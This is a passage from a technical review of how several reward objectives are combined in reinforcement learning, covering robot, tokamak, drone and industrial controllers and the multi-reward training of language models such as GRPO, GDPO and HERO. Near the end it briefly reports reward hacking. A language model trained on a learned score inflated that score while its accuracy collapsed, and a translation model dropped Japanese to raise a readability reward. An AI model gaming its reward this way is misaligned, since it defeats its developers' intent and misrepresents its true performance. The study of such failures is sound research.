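Suppose there are two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the regulariser's is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Plain addition gives (1, 1), which halves the progress on the task. The formula removes the part of the regulariser's gradient that opposes the task, leaving (0, 1). The sum is then (2, 1), which preserves all the progress on the task. When two task terms or two regularisers conflict, the program adjusts both gradients, following an earlier method called PCGrad.

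Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with plain PPO on 13 standard robot tasks, with ten runs of each. They report the difference between the two returns as a percentage of their average, so doubling the return counts as a 67% gain. GCR-PPO did better on 10 tasks, and its average gain across all 13 was 4.6%. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. The gains were larger where more pairs of gradients conflicted (a rank correlation of 0.74). A quadcopter with almost no conflict gained 1%. A two-legged robot called Digit, with about 31 conflicting pairs at a time, gained 34%, although its results also varied three times as much between runs.

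Engineers had already tuned those 13 rewards for PPO, so Munn and colleagues built harder tasks by adding goals such as low energy use or a long stride. The average gain was 79.7% on humanoid running and 2.6% on throwing a ball. A version that treated all components alike, without giving task terms priority, gained only 30.5% on running and lost 65.0% on throwing, though it did as well as the full method on the standard tasks. The extra computation lengthened training by up to 54%, or about 47 minutes.

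The priority also changes the effect of the weights. Suppose the gradients of a speed reward and a torque penalty are equal in size and opposite in direction. Plain PPO settles at this point, which is the compromise set by the expert's weights, while GCR-PPO removes the penalty's entire gradient and keeps increasing speed. Munn and colleagues classify the penalty for exceeding joint limits as a regulariser, so an expert who relies on such a penalty to protect the machine should label it as a task term or enforce the limit separately. They note that their scheme is not guaranteed to reach the Pareto front.

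Keeping the objectives separate can also make training worse. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk while an operator adjusted five aspects of its style, such as energy use and step width. They combined the objectives at four different points in PPO's calculations:

| Where the objectives are combined | Task reward | Unwanted change in other styles |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 0.761 | 0.285 |
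| After separate value estimates | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| In the training loss | 0.414 | 0.112 |
| In the gradients (PCGrad) | 0.393 | 0.114 |

Huang and colleagues found that adding up the rewards at the start gave almost twice the task reward of any other method, but adjusting one style disturbed the others more. PCGrad did about as badly on the task as the other two methods that combine the objectives later, which do not alter gradients, so the loss seems to come from separating the objectives rather than from PCGrad's projection. In a second simulator, where PCGrad was not tested, the other three methods had nearly equal task rewards, from 0.858 to 0.870. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Their PCGrad gave the task no priority, so its poor result does not contradict Munn and colleagues, whose version without priorities also failed on the harder tasks. *ORPG*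 (2026) applies separate gradients to language models trained on several rewards.

### Can a single number express several goals?

The strongest support for the reward hypothesis, the idea that one number is enough for any goal, is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. Shakerinava and colleagues restate its four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness:* the person can compare any two gambles.
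- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence:* mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number, however many goals lie behind it.

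A single-number reward can select B even though weighted sums do not. An expert can give no reward during a run and, at the end, give a reward equal to the lower of the two totals. B then receives 0.4, while A, C and every mixture of them receive 0. This requires the state to include the running totals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which rejects the hypothesis, similarly accepts that if the weights should depend on the situation, the expert can add the situation to the state.

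Critics instead dispute the conditions. Giving safety strict priority violates one of them, continuity. Let X be a good safe outcome, Y a mediocre safe one and Z a disaster. If any chance of disaster is worse than Y, then no mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y, as continuity requires. Shakerinava and colleagues use a theorem by Hausner to show that, without continuity, preferences that meet the other three conditions can still be represented numerically, but this may take a list of numbers compared in order of priority.

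A limit on an average breaks independence. If a heat pump may use at most 5 kWh a day on average, and heating uses 10 kWh a day while staying off uses none, then staying off every day is better than heating every day, which exceeds the limit. But if each option is mixed half and half with staying off, the preference reverses, because heating every other day meets the limit and is warmer than never heating. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* concludes that the best policy under such a limit may have to be random, whereas every ordinary reward has a best policy that isn't random. With an ordinary reward, a mixture's expected reward is the average of its parts, so it can't exceed that of the better part.

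For a particular machine, a large penalty can often have the same effect as strict priority. If rewards total at most 100 and any two policies that differ in accident risk differ by at least 1 in 1,000, a penalty above 100,000 per accident ensures that the safer policy always scores higher. But the expert has to know that smallest difference. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, the penalty has to exceed 100 million, and a program would struggle to learn from the much smaller ordinary rewards. Many operators would also reject strict priority once they realized that it forbids even the smallest extra risk, whatever the benefit.

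More expressive alternatives may be harder to optimise. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating a goal by the policy rankings each can produce. Rewards that depend only on the latest step cannot produce some of those rankings. Several alternatives, including temporal logic formulas and rewards with built-in memory, can each state a goal that the others cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive options are impractical to optimise in general, and they found none that was both highly expressive and easy to train with current methods.

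Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical case for keeping objectives separate. They imagine a mining company that could take a risky course and then fail to meet its contracts. The company knows the contract penalty but can't say how much the damage to its reputation would cost. To use a single reward, it would need that figure before training. The researchers propose rewarding only the amount mined, training policies for a range of possible reputation costs, and letting the managers choose after seeing what each policy does.

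## How does the choice of reward change the accuracy of the finished controller?

A rule for combining objectives determines how much each error counts relative to the others. The expert also has to decide how much an error of a given size reduces the reward, for example whether a miss of half a centimetre still earns the full reward and whether a miss of ten centimetres earns any. In one set of fusion experiments, a stricter reward cut a controller's average error by two-thirds on an easy task but nearly doubled it on a hard one.

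### Turning an error into a score

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues trained controllers for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They combined their objectives with the smooth minimum and trained the controllers in a simulator, using an algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). Each controller reads 92 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second.

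The reward measures how far the plasma is from what the operators asked for. One component covers the electric current through the plasma, and another covers its shape, measured at 32 points on the boundary. In some tasks, a third covers the *X-points*, where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero and the boundary crosses itself. The controller receives only raw magnetic readings, not these errors. The reward can still use the errors because the simulator calculates the state of the whole plasma and the finished controller runs without a reward.

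An error no larger than the "good" threshold scores 1, and an error equal to the "bad" threshold scores 0.1. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of a tokamak in San Diego, uses the same scheme. In slightly simplified notation, the score for an error e is

$$\text{score}(e)=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{\,x}}\right),\qquad x=\frac{e-\text{good}}{\text{bad}-\text{good}}$$

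Tracey and colleagues compared a loose pair of thresholds, taken from earlier work on TCV, with a strict pair:

| Error | Loose score (good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm) | Strict score (good 0, bad 2.5 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 cm | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The strict score rewards precision far more than the loose score does. Cutting the error from 0.6 to 0.2 cm adds 0.22 to the strict score but only 0.03 to the loose one, which stops rising once the error falls to 0.5 cm. The loose score is more useful far from the target. Early in training, cutting the error from 10 to 5 cm adds about 0.1 to the loose score but only 0.006 to the strict one.

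The difference between the two scores can matter in practice because, as Tracey and colleagues point out, real training has no perfect optimiser. Training improves a policy in small steps from noisy experience, so the reward must change noticeably wherever the policy is. In theory the difference should hardly matter, since both scores fall as the error grows and so favour much the same policy.

### A strict reward on an easy task

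In the first task, the controller takes over a simple, rounded plasma and holds it in place. Tracey and colleagues trained it separately with the loose thresholds, the strict ones, and thresholds that tightened gradually. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward for shape | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
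| Strict | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Gradually tightened | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The strict reward cut the shape error by 65%, and the two intervals do not overlap. The plasma current error also fell, though not by a statistically clear amount. The plasma starts where it should stay, so the controller earns high scores from the first step, and it doesn't matter that the strict score is almost flat at 10 cm.

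The gradual version did no better than the loose one, even though its "bad" threshold fell from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over 6 million updates and stayed there for the last 40% of training. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the changing reward disrupted the part of the program that estimates future rewards. The same plasma state earned different scores at different times, and stored experience kept its old scores until newer data replaced it. MPO also explores less as training goes on, which may have left the controller less able to adapt by the time the reward became strict. They did not test either explanation.

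### The same reward on a harder task

The second task was to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points, and then bring the two points together. This time the strict thresholds applied to the X-points.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Loose, then more of the same | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
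| Loose, then strict | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Strict from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

Switching to the strict reward for a second phase of training gave the best result. The X-point error was 57% lower than after the first phase alone, but part of that improvement came from training for longer. The fairer comparison is with the controller whose second phase used the loose reward. The strict reward gave an error 47% lower than that controller's, 0.289 cm compared with 0.541 cm, and the intervals are well separated.

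Training with the strict reward from the start gave the worst averages on all three measures. The interval for its X-point error runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 cm, so that average alone is weak evidence. But Tracey and colleagues also found that these controllers typically failed to form the snowflake at all, because they did not bring the second X-point to the right place.

They attribute this to exploration. A controller that has never made a second X-point will at first make one in the wrong place. Under the strict reward, this attempt scores close to zero, and so does a slightly better one, so the program can't use the scores to work out which changes help. Training can still succeed if random variation brings the point close enough, which would explain the wide spread between runs.

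The smooth minimum makes this problem worse because improving a component that already scores well above the worst one can lower the combined reward. With β = −5 and the X-point score stuck at zero, raising the shape score from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the reward from 0.05 to 0.03. The program isn't rewarded for the better shape, even though it might have been a step towards placing the X-point correctly.

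The goals themselves did not make this failure inevitable. Tracey and colleagues describe their objectives as "often complementary (or at least orthogonal)", meaning that they help one another or at least do not interfere. For instance, placing the X-points accurately helps get the boundary right. There are slight signs of a trade-off late in training. The controller that finished under the strict reward had somewhat larger shape and current errors than the one that continued under the loose reward, but these differences were not statistically significant.

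The two experiments support training with a loose reward and then a strict one when the controller first has to discover how to do the task. They do not show that a sudden switch works better than gradual tightening, because Tracey and colleagues tried gradual tightening only on the easy task and the switch only on the hard one.

### What remained on the real machine

Tracey and colleagues then ran some of the controllers on TCV itself. For the simple plasma, the strict reward had roughly halved the shape error in simulation, from 0.350 to 0.178 cm. On the machine, the controller trained with the strict reward had a larger error than the one trained with the loose reward, 0.863 cm against 0.698 cm. Each figure comes from a single discharge, so the difference may be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the more precise controller performed less well because the plasma's electrical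 resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. The gap between simulator and machine was larger than any improvement a stricter reward could produce in the simulator.

The snowflake result carried over better to the machine. The X-point error there was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm for an earlier controller. This is a fall of 52%, although the paper's text gives 59.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from newer training software, which had already cut the error on the machine from 1.209 to 0.698 cm for the simple plasma. The experiment ended early, when the controller lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over.

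### A bonus for changing mode

In October 2026, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues used a similar reward for a broader task in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*. Their controller, trained and tested only in simulation, starts up a plasma in EAST, a tokamak in China. It takes over a small plasma touching the inner wall, raises the current and density, and changes the plasma to a *diverted* mode, in which two X-points hold it off the wall. It must then keep the plasma in that mode until 1.2 seconds have passed. The same controller handles a family of targets, which it receives as inputs.

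The controller again has difficulty discovering the decisive step, here the change to the diverted phase. The change comes only after a few hundred control steps, and a controller that never attempts it can still earn a good reward by holding the plasma steady against the wall. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 per step for being in the diverted phase. The other components, combined by a smooth minimum, give at most 1, so even a badly controlled diverted plasma earns at least as much per step as a perfectly controlled one against the wall.

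They tested the controller on 1,024 combinations of targets:

| Target current | Reached diverted mode | Held it for over 0.5 s | Still diverted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues believe many of the failures at high current occurred because the machine cannot reach those targets without external heating. That would not explain why about a quarter of the attempts below 300 kA, a range the paper describes as reliably reachable, also failed to last.

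Around the change of mode, the controller stretched the plasma vertically much faster than the targets specified, which seems to be a side effect of the bonus. In three example runs, the plasma was already 1.8 times as tall as it was wide after 0.2 seconds, although the targets allowed 0.6 seconds to reach the final shape. Adishchev and colleagues link this to the size of the bonus, which makes the other components matter less near the transition. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, since a controller that gives up 0.5 of its tracking score on each of 30 steps loses 15 in total, ignoring discounting, and gets it back by reaching the diverted mode 15 steps sooner.

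They also suggest that the unusual shape may make the transition smoother and more stable, which would make the stretching a sensible strategy. The same behaviour appeared with almost all the settings and random seeds they tried. But they report no run without the bonus, so the experiment does not show how much the bonus contributed to the stretching or the 86% success rate.

The controller's precision was modest. It typically placed X-points about 8 cm from their targets, and smaller errors would have raised the reward only slightly. The reward scores an error d as 1/(1 + (d/γ)²), where γ is the error that scores 0.5 (a tolerance here, not the discount factor). For X-points, γ is 30 cm, so an 8 cm error scores 0.93 and eliminating it would add only 0.07. Adishchev and colleagues expect longer training and tighter margins to improve accuracy. They consider the present controller good enough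 for planning experiments but not for running the machine.

### Tightening in stages, or using both at once

Researchers who train humanoid robots to copy human movements face the same choice, and several tighten their limits gradually. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) lowers the tolerance in its tracking reward at a constant rate, so that the robot first learns the rough movement and then refines it. *ASAP* (2025) instead gradually lowers the error at which a training attempt ends, so that the robot can learn to balance before it has to follow the movement closely.

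Nai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HuMI*, report a failure like the one with the snowflake. Their robot had to place its hands precisely while kneeling, squatting or walking. When they only tightened the tolerance for the hands, the robot neglected whole-body coordination and became less stable. They had to wait until the robot had learned stable overall movement before demanding precision. They also made the tolerance depend on speed, requiring accuracy in a slow final grasp but not in a fast swing.

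Differences between the tasks may explain why these methods worked while gradual tightening did poorly on TCV. A humanoid has to learn to stay upright before precision matters, whereas the simple plasma was in place from the start. The learning algorithm could also matter, because MPO reuses stored experience with out-of-date scores. Algorithms such as PPO avoid this problem by discarding experience after each update.

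The humanoid's accuracy also depended on the speed of its training movements, not just the reward. Nai and colleagues trained the robot on movements replayed at varying speeds, which gave it time to correct small errors. When they removed the speed variation but kept the reward the same, the average hand error in a sword-drawing task rose from 15.7 to 21.2 mm, and successes fell from 17 of 20 attempts to 5 of 10.

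Penalties elsewhere in the reward can also limit accuracy. *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that a humanoid followed movements more successfully once its reward no longer penalised effort and abrupt control. Later training stages then recovered smooth, usable motion, which is another way of learning the difficult part first.

A designer can also avoid stages by paying for coarse and fine accuracy together. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, did this for a small simulated drone that flies to a point and hovers. Their baseline scores a horizontal distance of d metres as

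$$0.6\,e^{-0.5\,d^2}+0.4\,e^{-20\,d^2}$$

The first term is loose and the second is strict. A drone 1 m from the target gains 0.036 in reward by moving 10 cm closer, almost all of it from the first term. A drone 10 cm away gains 0.076 by reaching the target, almost all of it from the second term. The reward therefore gives useful guidance at both distances without having to change.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues adjusted these numbers to get three kinds of flight. For fast, "acrobatic" flight, they raised the 0.5 to 4, which rewards the drone mainly for getting close quickly. For slow, "inspection" flight, they also raised the 20 to 150 and put more weight on low speed. All three controllers used the same PPO settings and 6 million training steps, and results varied little between five random seeds. In 100 test flights from random starting positions, the controllers settled in the intended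 order of speed, and their steady errors were within about 2% of the target.

The three drones differed in more than their rewards. Training attempts ended when the drone reached a speed of 1.0 for the acrobatic drone, 0.8 for the baseline and 0.2 for the inspection drone, and a drone that is never allowed to fly fast will be slow under almost any reward. Lagos Suarez and colleagues also did not train a drone with only one of the two terms, so the case for combining them comes more from the arithmetic than from a comparison.

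### A repaired reward that still trained unreliably

A threshold won't help if the reward leaves out the target. The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated plant with delayed effects and hidden variables, built to resemble real industrial control. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which a controller has to raise an output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy consumption and wear. The default reward is minus the sum of energy consumption and wear. It has no term for reaching 70, so the controller earns the most reward by doing as little as possible.

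A reward based only on the squared error has the opposite fault. It puts no price on effort, and Gu and colleagues say that it encourages the controller to swing between extremes. They settled on

$$R=-\left[\left(\frac{\text{target}-\text{output}}{10}\right)^{2}+0.005\,C+0.005\,F\right]$$

where C is consumption and F is fatigue, or wear. They describe the two costs as tie-breakers, but the weights allow more than that. Two of their conventional controllers both held the output at 70, and their total rewards over 200 steps were −291.56 and −203.46. The difference, mostly consumption, comes to 0.44 per step, as much as a constant error of 6.6 units. A controller could therefore come out ahead by missing the target by several units if that were the only way to save so much energy.

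With the repaired reward, Gu and colleagues trained 50 controllers with each of three algorithms: SAC, DDPG and TD3 (a more stable successor to DDPG). The results for SAC varied widely. The DDPG and TD3 controllers split into two groups, one that solved the task and one that became stuck with a very low reward. One of the failed TD3 controllers drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The reward, the algorithm and the amount of training were the same in every TD3 run, so the difference came from random starting values and exploration. An expert who had trained only one controller might have mistaken a chance result for an effect of the reward.

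The best TD3 controller had set two of the plant's three inputs to constant values at the ends of their ranges. Gu and colleagues' remedy was to fix those inputs at the same values and control the third with a PID controller instead of TD3. A PID controller is the standard industrial type, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. This combination scored −203.46, slightly better than the best TD3 controller's −204.92, without the risk of a failed training run. The PID controller alone, with the two inputs at their neutral settings, scored −291.56. The combination used only two constants from the TD3 controller, so a simple search over settings might have found them too.

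### Does the reward or the algorithm matter more?

Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, varied the reward and the algorithm separately. They simulated a simple process whose sensor signals suffered noise, delays and deliberate interference. The learning program did not control the process directly but adjusted the settings of a conventional controller, either a PID or one that plans a few steps ahead. They tried four rewards for accuracy, each with PPO and with DDPG:

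- *Linear:* a penalty proportional to the error.
- *Exponential:* a penalty that rises steeply for large errors.
- *Progressive:* a reward for reducing the squared error since the last step.
- *Lyapunov:* a reward for reducing the squared error plus a multiple of the squared accumulated error.

The Lyapunov reward gave the most stable control and the best recovery from interference, followed by the exponential reward. The progressive reward led to fast learning but less robust controllers. The choice of reward affected results strongly with DDPG and less with PPO, so a ranking of rewards from one algorithm may not hold for another.

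The progressive reward also illustrates how a formula can set a trade-off that its author did not intend. Write e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on for the successive errors. By the same cancellation that protects potential-based hints, the discounted sum of the rewards over a long run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(e_t^2-e_{t+1}^2)=e_0^2-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}e_t^2$$

The first term on the right is fixed by the starting point, so rewarding progress is equivalent to penalizing the squared error at every step, with a weight of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this penalty is a hundred times smaller than the progress term's coefficient suggests. Garcés and colleagues' rewards also include penalties for control effort, which do not shrink in this way. The controller will therefore allow larger errors to reduce effort unless the expert scales up the progress term.

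### When better sensing does more than a better reward

The choice of reward made almost no difference in a 2023 study of air resistance, or drag. *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues) simulated a square body in a slow, two-dimensional flow. Swirls break away alternately from the body's rear edges and add to the drag, and two small jets can blow or suck air to stop them. One reward was the power saved through lower drag minus the power the jets used. The other combined drag with a penalty on sideways force, using a weight tuned in advance. Xia and colleagues tested each reward using both average and momentary values.

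When sensors in the wake gave full information about the flow, all four rewards led to similar performance. With sensors only on the back of the body, the momentary versions left the flow slightly unsteady, but all four still removed nearly all the avoidable drag. This is probably because the objectives do not conflict at the optimum. Once the swirls stop, drag is at its lowest, the sideways force disappears and the jets need almost no actuation, so all four rewards are close to their maximum.

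What the controller could measure mattered much more. Xia and colleagues kept the power reward but varied the sensing and the algorithm, comparing SAC with truncated quantile critics (TQC), a variant that corrects SAC's tendency to overestimate future rewards. The table shows the drag reduction as a share of the reduction that removing the swirls completely would achieve.

| Information available to the controller | TQC | SAC |
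|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the wake | 102% | about the same |
| Pressure on the back of the body | 56.0% | 46.3% |
| The same, plus recent readings and actions | 97.0% | 96.5% |

Adding a memory of the last 27 steps, about two cycles of the swirls, recovered most of the performance lost with the poorer sensors. The memory had to include the controller's own past actions, since with past pressures alone the figure was only 67%. The better algorithm added about ten points when information was scarce and almost nothing otherwise. Two sensors on the back of the body worked about as well as 64, but one was clearly worse.

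Missing information also explains a common fault in learned controllers, a small error that never goes away. A controller that receives only the present reading responds in the same way to a new disturbance and to an offset that has lasted for a second. PID controllers avoid this by adding up past errors. Tracey and colleagues gave their tokamak controller the average error in the plasma current so far as an extra input. In three training runs with that input, the lasting current error was considerably smaller than in three without it, but the shape error was slightly larger.

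Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a controller to keep a plasma at the right height. Its reward was the reduction in height error since the last step. They trained it on a simulation of one discharge and tested it on another, using a measure of total error that counts late errors more heavily. The learned controller scored 14.14, worse than the 6.67 of a conventional PID controller. With the same reward but the accumulated error added as a correction, it scored 3.06. The correction raised the average coil voltage from 24.4 to 30.3 volts, still below the PID controller's 35.7. In seven representative discharges on the real tokamak, learned control typically kept the average height error between 1 and 5 mm, about as accurate as the PID controller and with less coil effort.

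## What happens when language models are trained on several rewards at once?

A language model learns from rewards much as a controller does. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. For a maths problem, an engineer might reward a correct final answer, the required layout and a length below some limit. The model usually receives these rewards only when the answer is complete.

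A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, often 4 to 16, and a program adds up the rewards for each one. If answer j has a total reward of r_j, its *advantage* is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

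### Different successes, same signal

Adding the rewards before this step loses information, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. An answer that met both goals therefore gets no more credit than one that met a single goal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their totals.

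Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

| Total rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Sum of separately normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

In the second row, the two answers differ on both rewards, so the signal is twice as strong. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

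With two answers per question, GDPO's separate normalization of each reward changes only how much each question counts. In larger groups, it can also separate answers with equal totals. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The first three each total 1, so GRPO treats them alike. GDPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each, because fewer answers in the group were correct than well formatted.

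Normalizing each reward separately also keeps one reward from dominating just because its values vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had proposed it for this reason a few months earlier in *MO-GRPO*. They proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalization, both are 0.71.

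In one test, a model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had begun to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. When the rewards were normalized separately, both scores rose slightly.

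### GDPO in training

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model learns to call external programs. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that would distinguish the two pairs in the example. With this version, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

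Part of GDPO's gain may come from putting the rewards on the same scale. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could dominate the sum, much as oversized hints did in the pursuit experiment. GDPO removes this imbalance and also keeps different combinations of rewards distinct, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

The maths experiment avoids this problem because it gave a reward of either 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another of either 0 or 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American school competition. Each cell gives the share of answers that were correct, then the share that exceeded the length limit.

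| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, by as much as 6.3 points of accuracy. But every model solved fewer of these problems after training than before, so the benefit of GDPO was much shorter answers with less accuracy lost than under GRPO.

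Under both methods, the smallest model learned the easier goal first, earning nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO, where it kept rising. Under GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 of the 500 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this later decline to inaccurate advantages, but the training curves alone do not establish the cause.

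Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling task with a newer version of the test. GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but not with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.6% against 36.3%). *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write code using seven rewards. The two methods' average scores differed by no more than 0.2 points at three of the four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

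Hu and colleagues' method keeps the ordinary weighted sum but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, not on their scales. The divisor is the same for every answer to a question, so it changes how much each question counts without changing the order of its answers. The method scored higher than GRPO at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

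An expert who cares more about correctness than length can lower the weight on the length reward, but may have to lower it a lot. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, because the model learned to give short answers much more easily than correct ones.

They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Wolgast and Nieße's Replacement reward for power grids similarly withholds one reward until another condition is met. The change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, above its level before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. After the change, 12.3% of the model's answers were too long with GDPO, compared with 29.2% with GRPO. On this test, changing the reward helped at least as much as changing the normalization.

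*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for image captions. It normalizes the rewards for correctness, completeness and language quality separately, but gives the language reward only if the caption's length is within a set range around the length of a reference caption. The range has a lower limit because a model can avoid errors by writing very little.

### Letting a check limit a learned score

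A right-or-wrong check gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, because all the advantages are then zero. It can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checks on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to verify. The best rule-based check accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the right ones. A reward model, a neural network trained to rate answers, accepted up to 92% of the right answers, but at that setting it also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

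Their method, HERO, uses the check to divide the answers into two sets and the reward model to rank the answers within each set. Let s be an answer's score from the reward model, rescaled so that the lowest score in its set is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha s & \text{if the check rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if the check accepts it}\end{cases}$$

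With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer can therefore never receive a higher reward than an accepted one, whatever their learned scores. Three rejected answers with learned scores of 2, 5 and 8 receive −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Because these rewards differ, the model can learn even from a question it never answers correctly.

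These narrow bands limit the reward but not necessarily the advantage. If every answer in a group fails, the standard form of GRPO divides the small reward differences by their equally small standard deviation, which scales them up to the usual size. HERO's training signal in such groups comes entirely from the reward model. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect with potential-like hints, which can dominate the advantage even though their total contribution to the return is limited.

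HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. It has to apply this weight after normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any factor shared by the whole group.

Averaging the check and the learned score worked poorly. Tao and colleagues gave the check a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the trained models scored between 60.2 and 61.4 on the HardVerify-Math test. A model trained on the check alone scored 61.0, so adding the learned score made almost no difference. HERO scored 73.2. In a weighted average, a high learned score can outweigh a failed check, and models learn to exploit this. When Tao and colleagues trained a model on the learned score alone, using hard-to-verify problems, its average learned score rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, but its accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% to below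 20% between steps 50 and 100.

The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on two tests of hard-to-verify problems. The average was 47.1 before reinforcement learning.

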